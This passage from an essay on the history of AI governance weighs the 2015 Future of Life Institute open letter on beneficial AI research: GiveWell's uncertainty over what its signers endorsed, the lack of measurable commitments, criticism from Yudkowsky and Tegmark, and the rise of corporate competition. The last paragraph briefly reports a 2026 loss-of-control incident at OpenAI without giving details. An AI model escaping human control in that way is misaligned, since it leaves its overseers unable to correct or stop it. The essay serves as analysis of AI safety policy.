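The charity evaluator GiveWell, out of which Open Philanthropy grew, also read the letter. Its staff had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists did not engage with arguments about AI risk, and they paused that work when they heard about the conference, which they attended. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) cites the signers' recommendation as one reason to think useful research was possible. But the staff could not tell whether the signers had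 meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI.

GiveWell argued that either answer was a reason for concern. If the signers did mean to support that research, outsiders should take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without examining the question, and the people best placed to examine it might be failing to do so. The second half of this argument is unfair to the signers. The drafters had kept loss of control out of the four paragraphs, so a signer who made no comment on it may have been responding only to what the letter said. Because the argument leads to concern whatever the signers thought, their signatures also add very little to it. Still, the wording had a real drawback. GiveWell had money to spend and its staff had attended the San Juan meeting, yet it could not tell what the experts had endorsed.

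### Nothing to measure a signer against

The letter has no number, deadline or required result by which anyone could judge whether its signers had succeeded. Suppose a company signs it when two of its 200 researchers work on making AI robust, and three years later four of its 800 researchers do that work. The company has doubled its research on robustness, so it has "expanded" it as the letter recommends, but that research has fallen from 1 per cent of its effort to half a per cent. If a critic accused the company of ignoring the letter and the company disagreed, the text would not settle the dispute.

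Tegmark later suggested testing whether such a text has any force by writing down its opposite. He conceded that some of the 2017 Asilomar principles sound about as controversial as "Peace, love and motherhood are valuable", but he thought many had "real teeth" by this test. For instance, the claim that superintelligence is impossible contradicts the principle about not assuming upper limits on AI.

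Hardly anyone would disagree with most of the 2015 letter, since few people believe that AI systems should do what people don't want or that researchers should ignore the benefits to society. Only the claim that useful research can start now had real opponents, such as Andrew Ng, and even that claim is easy to accept for ordinary software. Because there was so little to oppose, the letter was easy to sign and nearly impossible to violate.

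The best defence of the mild wording is that nobody in 2015 knew how to write a stricter standard. Even the grants, which required a yearly progress report, had no clear measure of success. Open Philanthropy planned to follow the projects' papers and talks, but did not expect to be able to judge their success with confidence, because the benefits lay so far in the future. It thought the biggest risk of its grant was that the research would not help.

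This defence explains why the drafters set no technical standard, but not why they asked for no simpler commitments. A company could have promised to publish its safety tests or report accidents without waiting for a scientific discovery. FLI presumably saw that asking for such promises would lose it signatures from companies, and it wanted the signatures more than the promises.

### Did vague agreement give developers cover?

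Musk had worried before the conference that reckless researchers would claim to care about safety without acting on it. In 2015 GiveWell described a related effect, which it considered an advantage. It thought regulation would be premature, since people understood neither the risks nor the policy options well, and it guessed that supporting the field would not bring regulation on too early. If computer scientists seemed to be giving the risks more attention, "this would decrease the perceived need for regulation". People who now want regulation could see the same effect as a drawback, because the appearance of expert attention would reassure politicians whether or not the experts had solved anything.

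The sharpest later criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been in San Juan and signed the letter. In December 2015, Musk and several partners launched OpenAI, with the deep-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever on its staff. Musk and Sutskever are both in the conference photograph. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI's aim of developing AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without any need to make money. This language is close to the letter's. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark lists OpenAI among the signs that safety research was "here to stay".

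Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion. In a remark collected by Quotewise, he complains that a conference about the risk of AI disaster produced OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He does not name the conference, but he dates it to 2015, so he almost certainly means San Juan. He thought OpenAI's founders wanted to stop a secret elite from controlling AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely. In a podcast interview after the release of ChatGPT, he added that for the heads of AI companies "caring is easy to fake", and that they could hire a safety team and redefine safety as stopping a chatbot from using bad words.

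The strongest reason to think the wording did harm is that when everyone at a meeting agrees AI should be beneficial, those who want to build it quickly can leave feeling that they have joined the cause. But Yudkowsky blames what people did after the conference and does not mention the letter. Some of OpenAI's main backers, including Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, are not in the photograph, and there is no evidence that any of the founders needed the letter to justify their plans. A more frightening text might not have discouraged them either, because someone who believes that AI could destroy humanity may decide that careful people should build it first.

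Tegmark thinks a stronger text would have failed in 2015. He writes that "there's no way" the participants in Puerto Rico could have adopted the later Asilomar principles. He knew those participants well, but he was defending an approach he had chosen, and he doesn't report trying to offer them anything stronger. AI researchers warmly received the weapons letter six months later, which suggests that he may have underestimated them, at least on subjects other than superintelligence.

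A stronger text might also have gained signatures and still changed nothing. The Guardian (2023) reported that six months after the pause letter, companies were still developing the most ambitious systems. Tegmark said he had never expected the letter to stop them. Developers who ignored an explicit request in 2023 would surely have ignored one in 2015, so their freedom to continue did not depend on the mild wording. But the explicit request did at least make their refusal visible, whereas nobody can point to a company that refused to do what the 2015 letter recommended.

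### The companies the letter did not mention

The documents from San Juan also do not mention the possibility that a few companies would come to dominate AI. The Bloomberg journalist Joshua Brustein pointed this out in *AI is moving fast enough to break things. Sound familiar?* in 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, told him that this kind of competition did not yet exist in 2015.

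Aguirre is right that the rivalry of 2023 had not begun. OpenAI did not exist when he and his colleagues met in San Juan, and no company was selling a general-purpose chatbot to millions of people. But the conditions for that rivalry already existed. Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier for about $650 million, and DeepMind's founders sat on the conference's organizing committee. Tegmark and Russell had called the investment an arms race in their 2014 op-ed, whereas the letter describes it as "a virtuous cycle". The drafters had therefore noticed that companies were competing, and they, or whoever prepared the letter, described the competition in terms that the companies' own researchers could sign.

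In 2015, Tegmark's worry about money was that all the investment so far had gone into making systems more intelligent, as he told Malay Mail (2015) when he announced the grants. He was still thinking of FLI's usual race, between technology and wisdom. Eight years later, he told The Guardian that companies were in a "race to the bottom" that kept executives from stopping even if they wanted to. More research on safety, which is all the letter recommended, does not by itself solve that problem, because a company can know how to make its system safer and still release it early for fear that a rival will get there first.

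The Future of Life Institute's summary of its March 2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration now opens with the companies: "As companies race to deploy AI, humanity faces a fork". The institute's newsletter of 1 August 2026, titled "The most urgent warning shot yet", covers a loss-of-control incident at OpenAI and a request by more than 1,000 employees of AI companies for the option of slowing down.
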